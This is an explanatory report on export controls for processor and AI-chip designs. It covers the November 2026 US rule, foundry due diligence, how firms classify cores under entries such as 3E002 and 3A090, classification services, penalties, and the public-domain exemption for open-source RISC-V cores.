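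This evidence does not show that Russia vetoed a TPP limit. SIPRI's account concerns several additions, and the numbering is consistent with either a proposal that failed or one that its sponsors never submitted because they expected it to fail. The arrangement still functions to some extent, since the states agreed on revisions in 2024 and 2025, although these mostly concerned less contentious items.

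The United States introduced the 3A090 limits on its own in October 2022, mainly to restrict China's access to the chips used for advanced AI and supercomputers. Wassenaar would have been poorly suited to such a control even without Russia, because under its founding document it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Many participating states also did not want to restrict sales to China at the time, and negotiations would have given Chinese buyers months to stockpile chips.

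By September 2024, the United States was taking a more cooperative approach to some other technologies, including quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors. It published new controls together with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. This gives other countries a practical reason to copy the text of the controls closely, because their companies can then trade in the items with American firms more easily.

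Countries can act faster outside Wassenaar, and no hostile member can block them, but their rules then have gaps and differences that a consensus would have avoided. The A100's design is over the American limit but under the British one. A Wassenaar state that belongs to neither group may have no TPP limit, so a design firm there could export an equivalent design unless another country's rules also applied.

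### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the United States extended its controls on AI chips to more destinations and made it harder for some designers to have advanced chips manufactured. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made these changes as an interim final rule, so they took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but the new term does not change the TPP formula.

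Much of the rule concerns data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

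The new destinations are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also covers related software and technology, so it applies to designs. The law firm adds that the rule restores the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes.

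This restoration was necessary because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had replaced the requirements with a worldwide licensing system. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, but left it in the regulations. For 18 months, a firm that read the regulations literally would have thought it needed a licence for many exports that officials did not intend to police.

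Suppose an American firm wants to send the RTL for a data centre accelerator with a TPP of 5,000 to an independent chip company in Singapore. Before the new rule, the firm generally needed no licence under these controls unless the customer had a parent company in a country such as China. Now it needs one because the destination is Singapore, even if the customer is entirely Singaporean.

An exclusion covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting, but it is less clear how far it applies to designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary describes an exclusion for semiconductors, while Morrison Foerster refers more broadly to transactions. An American company that wants to share controlled RTL with its own engineers in Malaysia should check the wording of the regulation before relying on the exclusion.

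### Which designers can have advanced chips made

The rule's other change for chip designers concerns foundries. A foundry receives a layout and may not know what the chip is for or how fast it will be. In 2024, investigators found that an AI chip from Huawei contained processor dies made by TSMC, the largest foundry, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in January 2025.

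Under that rule, a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is presumed to belong in 3A090.a and to be for data centres unless the manufacturer shows that it is not controlled. Without that proof, the foundry needs an export licence wherever the rules require one for 3A090.a, even if the chip is a modest phone processor.

There were three ways to overcome the presumption. The first was for the designer to be on the US government's list of approved designers or to qualify as an authorised one. The other two required the company that packaged the chip, either the foundry itself or an approved packaging company, to confirm that the chip had few enough transistors. Small design firms without approved status were the main users of these two routes, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

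The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, if the packaged chip contains no high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that most large AI chips use). The manufacturer estimates the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. With a process that fits 200 million, a 150 mm² chip reaches the 30 billion limit.

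A foundry can do this calculation without understanding the design, so the test is practical, but transistor count is only loosely related to TPP. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors, so half an A100 would have about 27 billion and pass the test. That half-sized chip would still exceed the limits in 3A090.a because of its performance density, as calculated earlier. A buyer could have two of them made and connect them.

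This source similarly says the new rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip below the transistor limit and have AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. The rule closes both transistor-counting routes to any designer that is located in, or has an ultimate parent in, Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five added countries. Only approved or authorised designers from these places can still overcome the presumption.

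The change reaches well beyond AI chips. Suppose a small Malaysian firm licenses an ordinary Arm core and designs a 6-nanometre security camera chip with 5 billion transistors. Previously, the foundry could count the transistors and ship the chip. Now it has to treat the chip as a data centre AI chip unless the designer obtains approved or authorised status. This presumption applies to the foundry and the packaging company, so it doesn't by itself make the Arm core controlled technology. But the firm has little use for the core if it can't get the chip made and delivered.

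The rule also has costs for manufacturers. According to 이, six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and the Korean industry expects to lose some of this business. A reputable design firm in Singapore could also suffer because of a few front companies. The Bureau answers that the rule gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries, and a legitimate designer can still seek approval or have its foundry apply for an export licence.

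Xiaomi's phone chips are probably affected too. The XRING O1 has about 19 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, so under the January 2025 rule its foundry could have relied on the transistor count. Xiaomi is headquartered in China, which is in Country Group D:5, so the foundry can no longer do this for new shipments. The United States seems unlikely to approve Xiaomi as a designer. Even if Britain permits Xiaomi to obtain the design of Arm's fastest phone core, Xiaomi may still need an American export licence before a foundry in Taiwan can send it the finished chips.

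## How a firm decides whether a design crosses a limit

Governments rarely look at a processor design before it goes abroad. The British guidance *UK strategic export controls* makes exporters responsible for checking whether an item needs a licence, and American exporters have the same duty. A design firm therefore classifies its own products, deciding which control-list entry, if any, covers each one, and it may not discover a mistake for years.

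### A classification from start to finish

Suppose a firm in Cambridge wants to license a new server core to a chip maker abroad. The core has three 128-bit vector pipes. All three can add, but only two can multiply.

The firm first works out what it will send, because one product name can cover several kinds of item. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2026 lists subsystems in RTL, subsystems in GDSII (a common file format for layouts), chiplets (small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package) and complete chips. The subsystems are technology in either form, while the chiplets and complete chips are hardware. The Cambridge firm plans to send RTL, manuals, a test suite and advice from its engineers. It starts with the RTL, because whether most of the other material is controlled depends on it.

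It then lists the entries that could apply.

| Entry | Designs to check | What the firm has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3E002 | Processor cores of 32 bits or more | Vector calculations and results per cycle |
| 3E001, with 3A090 (US) or 3A501 (UK and EU) | AI accelerators, graphics processors, large matrix units | TPP and, in the US, performance density |
| 3E001, with 3A001 | Designs for chips that withstand radiation or extreme temperatures | The chip's ratings |
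| 4E001 | Circuits that let many processors share memory | APP of the whole computer |
| 3E505 | Layouts for gate-all-around transistors | Type of transistor |
| Category 5, part 2 | Cores with encryption functions | Mainly the length of the encryption keys |

A firm must check its design against the entries in the law in force on the day of the export. Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls*, a consultancy's summary of recent British changes, points exporters to the new "5" entries and to national entries that begin with PL. The consolidated British list of December 2025 doesn't include the amendments that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade planned for 1 December 2026.

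The main candidate for the Cambridge core is 3E002. Paragraph a doesn't apply because the vector registers hold only four 32-bit numbers. Paragraph b sets a limit of four 64-bit results per cycle, and additions count as results. The core is over this limit because its three pipes can each do two additions per cycle, producing six results. The datasheet figure of four multiply-adds per cycle is exactly at the limit, but it covers only two of the pipes.

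That answer depends on how many vector instructions the core can start per cycle, which the datasheet might leave out. If it can start only two, the third pipe adds flexibility but not peak speed, and the total is four if a multiply-add counts as one result. A compliance officer would need to ask the engineer who designed the scheduler.

Suppose the core can start three. The firm then checks the exclusions, and none clearly applies. The RTL isn't tied to an old manufacturing process, customers receive the files in confidence, and the exclusion for "multimedia extensions" is hard to argue for a general-purpose server core.

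Finally, the firm should record the version of the RTL, the options it includes, the legal text and its date, the calculation, and how the firm interpreted any unclear term. The uncertainty over fused multiply-adds doesn't matter here, because counting each as two results raises the total from six to ten, and both are above the limit. For a core that produces four results on one interpretation and eight on the other, the choice of interpretation would determine whether the design crosses the limit.

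If the firm needs an export licence, it can use the record in its application. *Using SPIRE to get an export licence*, the British guide to the online application system, asks exporters to have the classification and supporting technical documents ready before they apply. Alternatively, the firm could remove the third pipe's 64-bit adder from the version it sends abroad. The core would then be within the limit in paragraph b if a multiply-add counts as one result, but still over it if a multiply-add counts as two.

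### Asking the government in Britain

The British government has suspended its service for exporters who can't classify an item themselves. The Export Control Organisation's *Welcome to SPIRE*, the login page of the licensing system, gives 12 October 2026 as the start of the suspension and refers exporters to a notice about a "temporary pause".

The previous suspension of the control list classification service lasted four years. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2018/15* (2018) announced that the service, closed since June 2014, would return in June 2018, and asked exporters to limit each enquiry to four items. *Control list classification service reinstated*, an article on a trade institute's website, attributed the closure to staffing and resource pressures.

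Even when the service is running, its answers don't bind anyone the way a licence does. The Export Control Joint Unit's *ECJU service and performance code* describes them as "non-statutory advice". An answer would still be valuable evidence that a firm had acted in good faith. The code sets time targets for licence applications but none for classification enquiries.

A firm can't use the other British services to find out whether its design crosses a limit. The search tool in the Export Control Organisation's *OGEL and Goods Checker Tools* could lead a firm to 3E002, but it can't determine how many results the firm's core produces. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2023/21 End User Advisory Service* (2023) restricts the advice service about customers to exporters who have already established that their goods are not on any control list.

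For now, a British firm that wants an official view of a borderline core probably has to apply for a licence, and officials can reply that the firm doesn't need one. For applications that other departments also review, the Export Control Joint Unit aims to decide 70% within 20 working days and 99% within 60, counting from when the applicant has supplied full documentation.

This is an awkward way to get a classification, because a standard application concerns a particular customer and destination, and a design firm would like to know a core's status before it starts selling. The unit also advises exporters not to sign a binding contract until they have the licence. A chip maker choosing a core for a product two years away may not want to wait 12 weeks to learn whether it can have the design.

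### Asking the government in the United States

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts formal classification requests for up to six items at a time, with technical documents detailed enough to support an answer. The firm must propose an entry and explain its choice using the limits in that entry. If it can't, it must identify the ambiguity that prevented this. A firm unsure how to count a multiply-add could therefore write, "This core produces four results per cycle if a multiply-add is one result and eight if it is two."

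A firm can ask for an advisory opinion on broader questions or on a particular sale. BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets the time limits in the table.

| | British classification service | American classification request | American advisory opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items in each request | Four, under the 2018 notice | Six, with exceptions | No set number |
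| Time limit | None published | 14 calendar days | 30 calendar days |
| What the answer covers | Whether an item is on the British lists | Which American entry covers the item | Interpretation of the rules, or whether a sale needs a licence |
| Main limitation | Non-statutory advice | Doesn't settle whether American rules apply to the item | Doesn't commit BIS to granting a licence |

The last row matters for a foreign design because BIS could confirm that a core developed in Cambridge fits the American version of 3E002 without deciding whether the core is subject to American rules. The rule on time limits conflicts slightly with this, since it gives "whether or not the item is subject to" those rules as an example of what an answer will contain. But under the rule on requests, a classification expressly does not settle the point, and that rule seems the safer one to follow.

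An official classification is also only as reliable as the firm's description of its product. In 2021, FLIR, an American maker of infrared cameras, paid about $308,000 to settle allegations that it had given officials inaccurate or incomplete information while seeking lighter controls on a new infrared sensor chip. A firm that left the fastest setting out of its description of a configurable core could face similar allegations.

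### Why designs are harder to classify than chips

Classifying a finished chip can be difficult too, but usually because the exporter lacks information that the manufacturer has. On Intel's support forum, a user asked for the figures needed to check a Core i3-6100E processor against 3A090. Intel's staff asked where the user had bought the chip but never posted the figures. A rough calculation from the chip's published specifications gives a TPP below 20, compared with the limit of 4,800.

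Some of the figures a design firm needs can't be measured until the chip is made. To calculate TPP and APP, the firm has to estimate the clock speed for a particular manufacturing process, but the customer may choose a better process or run the chip faster than estimated.

The customer may also decide how many copies of the design to put on a chip. This number makes little difference under 3E002 if the limits apply to each core separately, but it can determine whether an accelerator crosses a limit. The licensor might not learn the number until the customer reports its royalties.

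Customers often choose the features of the core. The UK government's definition of development includes "configuration design", so choosing these features is part of developing the chip, and the information a customer needs to do so can count as technology. The firm therefore has to decide whether to classify the version the customer ordered or the fastest version the files can produce.

A design also keeps changing after the sale. A new release might add a vector pipeline or add multiplication to an existing one. The law might also change while the core stays the same, so that the next correction could need a licence when the original delivery didn't. A firm that classifies a core only at launch can easily miss both kinds of change, so it makes more sense to check again whenever engineers change the arithmetic units or the scheduler, and whenever a government amends the relevant entry.

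### An AI tile that customers can copy

Many AI chips contain a grid of identical blocks called tiles. Suppose a firm licenses the RTL for a tile with 4,096 units, each of which completes one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. At 1.5 GHz, the tile performs about 6.14 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 6.14 × 16, or about 197.

The customer can put as many tiles on a chip as will fit. A chip that its maker didn't design or market for data centres stays under the American limit with 24 tiles (a TPP of 4,719) and crosses it with 25 (4,915). Data centre chips also have to pass the density tests, so they can come under control with far fewer tiles.

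| Tiles on the chip | TPP | Data centre chip, US | Other chip, US | Any chip, UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 197 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 8 | 1,573 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 9 | 1,769 | Depends on the chip's area | Outside | Outside |
| 24 | 4,719 | Controlled in practice | Outside | Outside |
| 25 | 4,915 | Controlled | Controlled | Outside |
| 31 | 6,095 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

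A data centre chip with 24 tiles could stay within the limit only if its area exceeded about 2,950 mm², but factories can normally print no more than about 860 mm² in one piece.

The 24-tile chip for other uses is also very close to the limit. At 1.53 GHz instead of 1.5, its TPP would exceed 4,800, and no design firm can predict a customer's clock speed to within 2%. If the firm later updated each unit so that it could also complete four 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle, the TPP of one tile would double to about 393, and at most 12 tiles would fit under 4,800.

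It is much less clear what the licensor has exported when it sends the RTL for one tile. The US entry 3E001 covers technology "required" for chips in 3A090. The multiply-accumulate units provide all of such a chip's TPP, and required technology stays controlled even when someone uses it in a product below the limit. On that argument, the tile needs an export licence even if the customer will use only one, in earbuds.

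This argument has no obvious stopping point. One multiply-accumulate unit at 1.5 GHz has a TPP of 0.048, so 100,000 copies of a textbook multiplier would reach 4,800. By the same reasoning, every multiplier design would be peculiarly responsible for a controlled level of performance, which can't be right. The American worked example on the meaning of "required" also counts against the argument, because it excludes techniques that can't take a product past the limit by themselves, and one tile takes a chip only to a TPP of 197.

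A customer with the design for one tile needs little more from the licensor to reach a higher total processing performance (TPP), because copying the tile takes no new information. The customer still needs circuits that connect the tiles and supply them with data. These circuits don't count towards TPP, but without them the chip would be nearly useless despite its high TPP.

A tile on its own is probably not required technology, but a package for building large arrays probably is. Many licensors supply a generator, a program that produces RTL for whatever number of tiles the customer requests. If the generator accepts up to 64 tiles, it can produce a design with a TPP of about 12,580, and the firm has effectively delivered that design. With a maximum of eight tiles, every design it can produce is below all the limits in the table at 1.5 GHz. A firm that licenses single tiles still has good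 reason to ask BIS, because the text gives some support to the argument that they are controlled.

The definition of "required" doesn't include the customer's plans, so identical files should get the same classification whether they go to an earbud maker or a maker of data centre chips. The customer's plans do matter under the separate end-use rules and when a government decides whether to grant a licence.

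### A core with a choice of vector lengths

Companies already sell processor designs with long vector registers. The Design & Reuse catalogue, for example, lists a *64-bit RISC-V Multicore Processor with 1024-bit Vector Extension*. A 1024-bit register holds 32 numbers of 32 bits, just enough to meet the definition of a vector unit in 3E002.a.

Suppose a firm sells a RISC-V core whose customers can choose registers of 256, 512 or 1,024 bits. It has three floating-point vector pipes, each of which completes one 64-bit result per cycle, and it has no fixed-point multiply-accumulate instructions. Leaving aside RISC-V's ability to group registers, the three settings give these results:

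| Register length | 32-bit numbers in each register | Vector calculations at once | 64-bit results per cycle | Result under 3E002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 bits | 8 | 3 | 3 | Inside: no "vector processor unit" |
| 512 bits | 16 | 3 | 3 | Inside: no "vector processor unit" |
| 1,024 bits | 32 | 3 | 3 | Over the limit in paragraph a |

The peak speed is the same in every row because a pipe completes one result per cycle whatever the register length. It takes eight cycles to process a 512-bit register of 64-bit numbers and 16 cycles to process a 1,024-bit one. Choosing the longest registers makes the core subject to export controls without making its arithmetic faster.

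If a customer orders a 512-bit core, the firm would like to classify that core. The words "designed to perform" in paragraph a could equally refer to the configuration the firm ships or to the most its engineers built the design to do. The better reading depends largely on the form of the files.

If the customer can change a setting in the RTL from 512 to 1,024 bits, the firm has delivered the 1,024-bit core, even if the contract forbids the change. The firm would be in a much stronger position if it delivered only a fixed 512-bit version, because the customer would then have to rework the registers and the circuits around them to reach 1,024 bits. If a support engineer explained how to do this, the explanation could be controlled technology.

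An untested setting is harder to judge. For example, the RTL may accept 1,024 while the manual gives 512 as the maximum, and the firm may never have tested the longer setting. The firm could argue that it didn't design the core for that setting, but the argument would look weak if an official tried the setting and the core ran well.

The firm could also stay within paragraph a by offering long registers or a third pipe, but not both in the same core. A design crosses the limit only if it can perform more than two vector calculations at once, so a version with two pipes is within it even with 1,024-bit registers. The firm would have to enforce this by leaving circuits out of the files, because a customer could delete a software check that rejected the combination.

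### What Arm reports

Arm's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to American investors, for the year to March 2025 warned that shortcomings in its systems and processes had led it to break laws or regulations "in the past" and could do so again. It named licensing and export controls as complex areas where compliance can be particularly challenging.

The sentence in Arm's annual report is about laws and regulations generally, so the failure could have involved something other than a misclassified core, such as late paperwork or a customer on a restricted list. Companies fill this part of an annual report with cautious language, mostly about things that might happen, but "in the past" means that a failure did occur.

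In the report for the following year, Arm said it had a compliance programme and had met demand by licensing cores below the export control thresholds. It gave customers' "need for certainty" as one reason. A chip maker may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip, so it has a strong reason to prefer a core whose supply doesn't depend on an official's decision.

### The cost of missing a control

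Exporting controlled items without the correct licence is a crime in Britain. *Strategic export control licence*, a regional business guide from HEY Growth Hub, lists penalties ranging from loss of a licence to ten years in prison. They include seizure of the goods, which is of little use if a customer has already copied a design, and compound penalties, which are payments that settle a case without a prosecution.

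American law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. Civil penalties can reach roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and BIS can impose them even for an honest mistake. Each delivery can count as a separate violation, so a firm that misclassified a core and then sent 100 sets of controlled files could in theory face about $37.5 million in civil penalties, though settlements are usually far below the maximum.

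A mistake can also disrupt the customer's project. Under American rules, a firm that learns it has exported a design illegally generally can't keep supporting the design without permission. If this happened a year before production, the customer could be left with a core that nobody was allowed to help fix.

No government appears to have published a case against a firm for misclassifying a processor core under 3E002. In one of the closest cases, Aeroflex, an American electronics manufacturer, agreed in 2013 to an $8 million penalty after the State Department alleged, among other things, that it had treated microelectronics on the US military list as dual-use items. The case concerned which list applied, not whether a product exceeded a performance limit.

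In a much larger case in July 2025, Cadence, which sells chip design tools and ready-made circuit designs, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports to a Chinese military university that was under American restrictions. The problem was the customer's identity rather than a classification error, so calculating results per cycle correctly wouldn't have prevented it.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that firms classify cores correctly. Few firms sell cores near the limits, and outsiders usually can't see what a customer received. British authorities also settle some cases without naming the exporter.

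### The cost of excess caution

A firm can avoid most of this risk by treating every doubtful design as controlled. But a correction that could have gone out the same day might then wait weeks for a licence, and engineers in other countries could lose access to files they need. Some customers would choose a slower core or another supplier.

A broader licence reduces the delay because it can cover repeated transfers. Britain's open individual licences do this, but the Export Control Joint Unit's target is to process only 60% of applications for them within 60 working days. The Export Control Organisation also refuses to add new items or destinations to an existing licence, so a design firm must apply again when it launches a new controlled core or finds a customer in a country the licence doesn't cover.

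Not every lost sale results from excess caution. In 2022, Arm decided that it couldn't sell its fastest server cores to Alibaba because it expected governments to refuse permission, not because it misjudged whether it needed permission. Arm says that being unable to sell such cores in China has had no material effect on its business so far, but it has slower cores to offer instead. A small firm with a single product may have nothing else to sell if it wrongly decides that the product exceeds the limit.

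Caution is also hard to measure from outside. Penalties appear in public notices, but nobody publishes a list of sales that firms gave up because they misread an entry. A compliance officer may face prosecution for wrongly approving an export, but probably only complaints from the sales team for wrongly blocking one. That gives firms a reason to treat a design as controlled when they are unsure, especially in Britain while the classification service is closed.

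## Published instruction sets and open-source cores

The Wassenaar controls on technology and software exempt anything "in the public domain". Unlike a firm that supplies a core in confidence, someone who posts a complete core on a public website for anyone to copy therefore doesn't normally have to work out how many results the core completes per cycle. The exemption is why anyone can share RISC-V, the open instruction set, without an export licence. Some American politicians have wanted to change that since 2023.

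### What counts as public

The European Commission's list uses the Wassenaar definition of "in the public domain", which covers technology or software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions alone don't disqualify it. In copyright law, a work enters the public domain only when nobody holds the copyright any more. Nearly all open-source code is under copyright, so it isn't in the public domain in that sense, but it can still meet the Wassenaar definition.

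Open-source licences let people copy code on certain conditions, such as crediting its authors. Some also require anyone who passes on a modified version to supply the source code. These conditions rest on copyright, so they shouldn't take a design out of the public domain. A patent doesn't either, because it only lets the owner stop others from using an invention, and anyone may still share its description. A confidentiality agreement does take a design out of the public domain, because it limits who may see the information.

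In the American rules, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists ways to publish information, including library collections, conferences open to the interested public, and websites that anyone can visit. Information that people have to pay for can also count as published, as long as anyone who wants to buy it can. The rules make exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts. The encryption exception could matter for a core with encryption circuits if officials regarded its RTL as software.

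The General Technology Note exempts public information from the controls, and 3E002 covers technology only "according to" that note. The exemption therefore applies to a published core whether it completes one result per cycle or 64. The General Software Note has the same exemption, so published RTL is exempt whether it counts as software or technology.

The exemption is practical because the British government gains nothing by stopping a firm in Cambridge from emailing a design that a chip maker in Shanghai can download.

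The exemption covers information but not hardware. A data centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,000 exceeds the American limit even if all its RTL is public. A Chinese designer who starts from an open core still has to find a foundry that can make the chip.

### Research and patent applications

If a university wants to share a design with foreign colleagues before publishing it, the Wassenaar exemption for basic scientific research won't often apply, because a project to build a fast core has a practical aim.

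The American exemption is broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A laboratory in Texas could thus let a Chinese doctoral student work on a core that completes eight results per cycle if the laboratory intends to publish the design and is free to do so.

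A sponsor can check the results before publication to protect its confidential information, or delay publication briefly to protect patent rights. But once the laboratory decides to keep the next version private and sell it, that version comes under American rules. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled information that a company gives the researchers. If Arm lent the laboratory confidential RTL for a fast server core, the student might need a licence to see it even though the laboratory planned to publish its findings.

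The patent exemption is narrower and matters mostly before a patent office publishes an application, usually after 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* exempts technology in published patents and applications, and in certain unpublished ones, from American rules. For example, an American lawyer can draft an application entirely from a foreign inventor's technology and send it back for signature.

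### Four kinds of processor information

| Item | Public? | Could 3E002 cover it if it were secret? | Export licence needed under 3E002? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISC-V specification | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Arm's published architecture manuals | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| RTL of XiangShan, an open-source core | Yes | Yes, if the core is over a limit | No |
| Commercial RISC-V core supplied in confidence | No | Yes, if the core is over a limit | Yes, if the core is over a limit |

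RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* describes it as a royalty-free standard that designers can modify freely. The specification allows vector registers of up to 65,536 bits, long enough for 2,048 numbers of 32 bits, but it contains no circuit designs for them and doesn't fix how many results a core completes per cycle. The specification therefore falls outside 3E002 for two separate reasons: it is public, and it isn't "required" technology.

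Both reasons also apply to Arm's architecture manuals. Anyone can download the main one, which has more than 10,000 pages. Arm restricts copying, but that is a copyright restriction. A firm needs a design licence from Arm to build its own processor from the manual, but it can use the RISC-V specification without anyone's permission.

XiangShan is a high-performance RISC-V core from a project led by the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing. The developers publish its source code in Chisel, a language that engineers use to generate Verilog. Unlike the two specifications, XiangShan is a circuit design, so a fast version would fall under 3E002 without the public-domain exemption. Because of the exemption, a British engineer can download the code and email an unmodified copy to a chip maker in China without needing a licence under that entry.

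Unpublished changes to an open-source core can still need an export licence. Suppose an open core completes four 64-bit results per cycle, and a firm in Cambridge widens it to eight and supplies the new version in confidence. The firm's changes need a licence because they take the core over the limit.

The case is less clear if the open core already completes eight results per cycle and the firm privately improves only the branch predictor. The firm would then need a licence only under the broad reading of "required". A private layout of the same core raises a similar problem, because the layout makes the core ready to manufacture but the published RTL already determines the number of results per cycle.

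A commercial RISC-V core that a firm supplies to customers in confidence is not exempt from the controls just because its instruction set is open. The firm counts the core's vector calculations and results as Arm would, including for any options that customers can configure.

### Private help with an open core

Companies that build chips from open cores often pay for engineering support, but the exemption covers only information that is already public. An engineer who explains the published manual passes on nothing new, but if she tells a foreign customer how to rearrange the scheduler so that the core completes eight results per cycle instead of four, her advice is probably controlled technology.

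She could avoid the problem by posting her answer on the project's public forum, if her employer and the customer agree. Sending it privately to the project's maintainers for later publication is less safe. American rules exempt some submissions of unpublished work, but the recipients they list are co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, and organisers of open gatherings. The maintainers may not fall into any of these groups.

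In a few cases, Americans can need a licence even to give help based entirely on public information. U.S. rules cover certain activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world, such as support for nuclear weapons, missiles or some military intelligence users. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military intelligence agency build a system around XiangShan could need a licence even if everything she explained was already public.

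### Publishing a design to free it from control

Once a firm publishes a fast core without restrictions, the design is in the public domain. It is less clear whether the firm needs a licence to publish it. Wassenaar's definition of "in the public domain" covers information that "has" been made available, and the design has not been made available before the upload. A strict official could therefore treat the upload itself as an export of controlled technology.

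In a loosely comparable case from biology, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier in 2012 to obtain an export licence before he sent a paper on bird flu to the American journal *Science*. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. A European firm with a core over the limit would be wise to ask its government before publishing it. The American rule on published information counts posting on a public website as publication and doesn't require prior approval.

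Read literally, the Wassenaar wording also has a loophole. The American definition requires the information to be available "to the public", but the Wassenaar one omits those words. A firm could therefore send a core to one customer, allow that customer to pass it on to anyone, and claim that the core is in the public domain. An official probably wouldn't accept this, since it is hard to see how a design that only two companies possess could be in the *public* domain.

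A more serious possibility is that a firm publishes only part of a core. On the narrow reading, the required technology may be just the few thousand lines that let the core start enough operations at once. If the firm published those lines, they would be exempt, and the rest of the core could stay confidential without being "required". The text seems to allow this, but a government that preferred the broad reading would object that the firm was still supplying a complete fast core in confidence.

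A firm that publishes a whole core loses revenue, because anyone, including competitors, can then use it without paying. Arm could remove the Neoverse V3 from 3E002 control by publishing its RTL, but it would be giving away one of its most valuable products. Publication suits a firm that earns its money elsewhere, such as from chips or support, although private support could still need an export licence.

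### The American debate on RISC-V

RISC-V's governing body, RISC-V International, moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it did so partly to protect itself from the politics of the chip industry. The move did not affect the specification's exemption. It matters more for possible future rules, because the United States can regulate an American organisation much more easily than a Swiss one.

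In October 2023, several members of Congress called for restrictions. Senator Marco Rubio told Reuters that China was developing open-source chip designs "to dodge our sanctions", as Dawn reported. Senator Mark Warner said he feared that export-control laws weren't equipped to deal with open source.

Lawmakers followed with a formal request on 1 November, in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce published by the House committee on competition with China (Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before engaging with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. They wrote that China reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, and that companies on the Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign organisations, were working with the technology.

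The lawmakers compared their proposal to existing licence requirements for "other semiconductor architecture technologies". This comparison is misleading because the existing requirements can apply to fast Arm cores, and to fast RISC-V cores that a firm supplies in confidence, but not to either instruction set. CSET similarly found that American controls didn't cover chip architectures "except in narrow circumstances".

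The lawmakers' worry about the future is better founded. CSET pointed out that ordinary processors could eventually exceed the performance limits for AI chips. Arm's AGI CPU has a TPP of perhaps 1,030, already about two-thirds of the lowest threshold, 1,600. If the United States restricted such processors, Chinese firms with an open instruction set and several years of experience would find it easier to design their own.

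RISC-V International objected that restrictions would split the industry, and its chief executive at the time, Calista Redmond, warned of "a world of incompatible solutions", TechCentral reported. She compared RISC-V with open standards such as Ethernet and USB, and said that no single company or country controlled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Responds to U.S. Lawmakers*. RISC-V International told the House committee that it published standards and didn't supply chip designs or open-source cores, according to ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, added that companies had little reason to contribute anything sensitive to a free standard, because they would be giving it away.

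Smaller firms had their own concerns. In bunniestudios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, an American who designs and manufactures electronics told the White House that his products used RISC-V-based processors. He got tools and designs from the open-source community and contributed his improvements to it.

The Commerce Department replied to the lawmakers in April 2024 but made no commitments. It said it was reviewing the risks and assessing whether it had powers that could "effectively address any potential concerns", according to South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China's use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*. It also said it would have to be careful not to harm American companies in international RISC-V groups.

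In April 2025, a consultant named Baums said controls on open source were "imminent", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control Crackdown on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says* (2025). He said one way the government could go after RISC-V was to put its Chinese contributors on the Entity List, as it had with Huawei.

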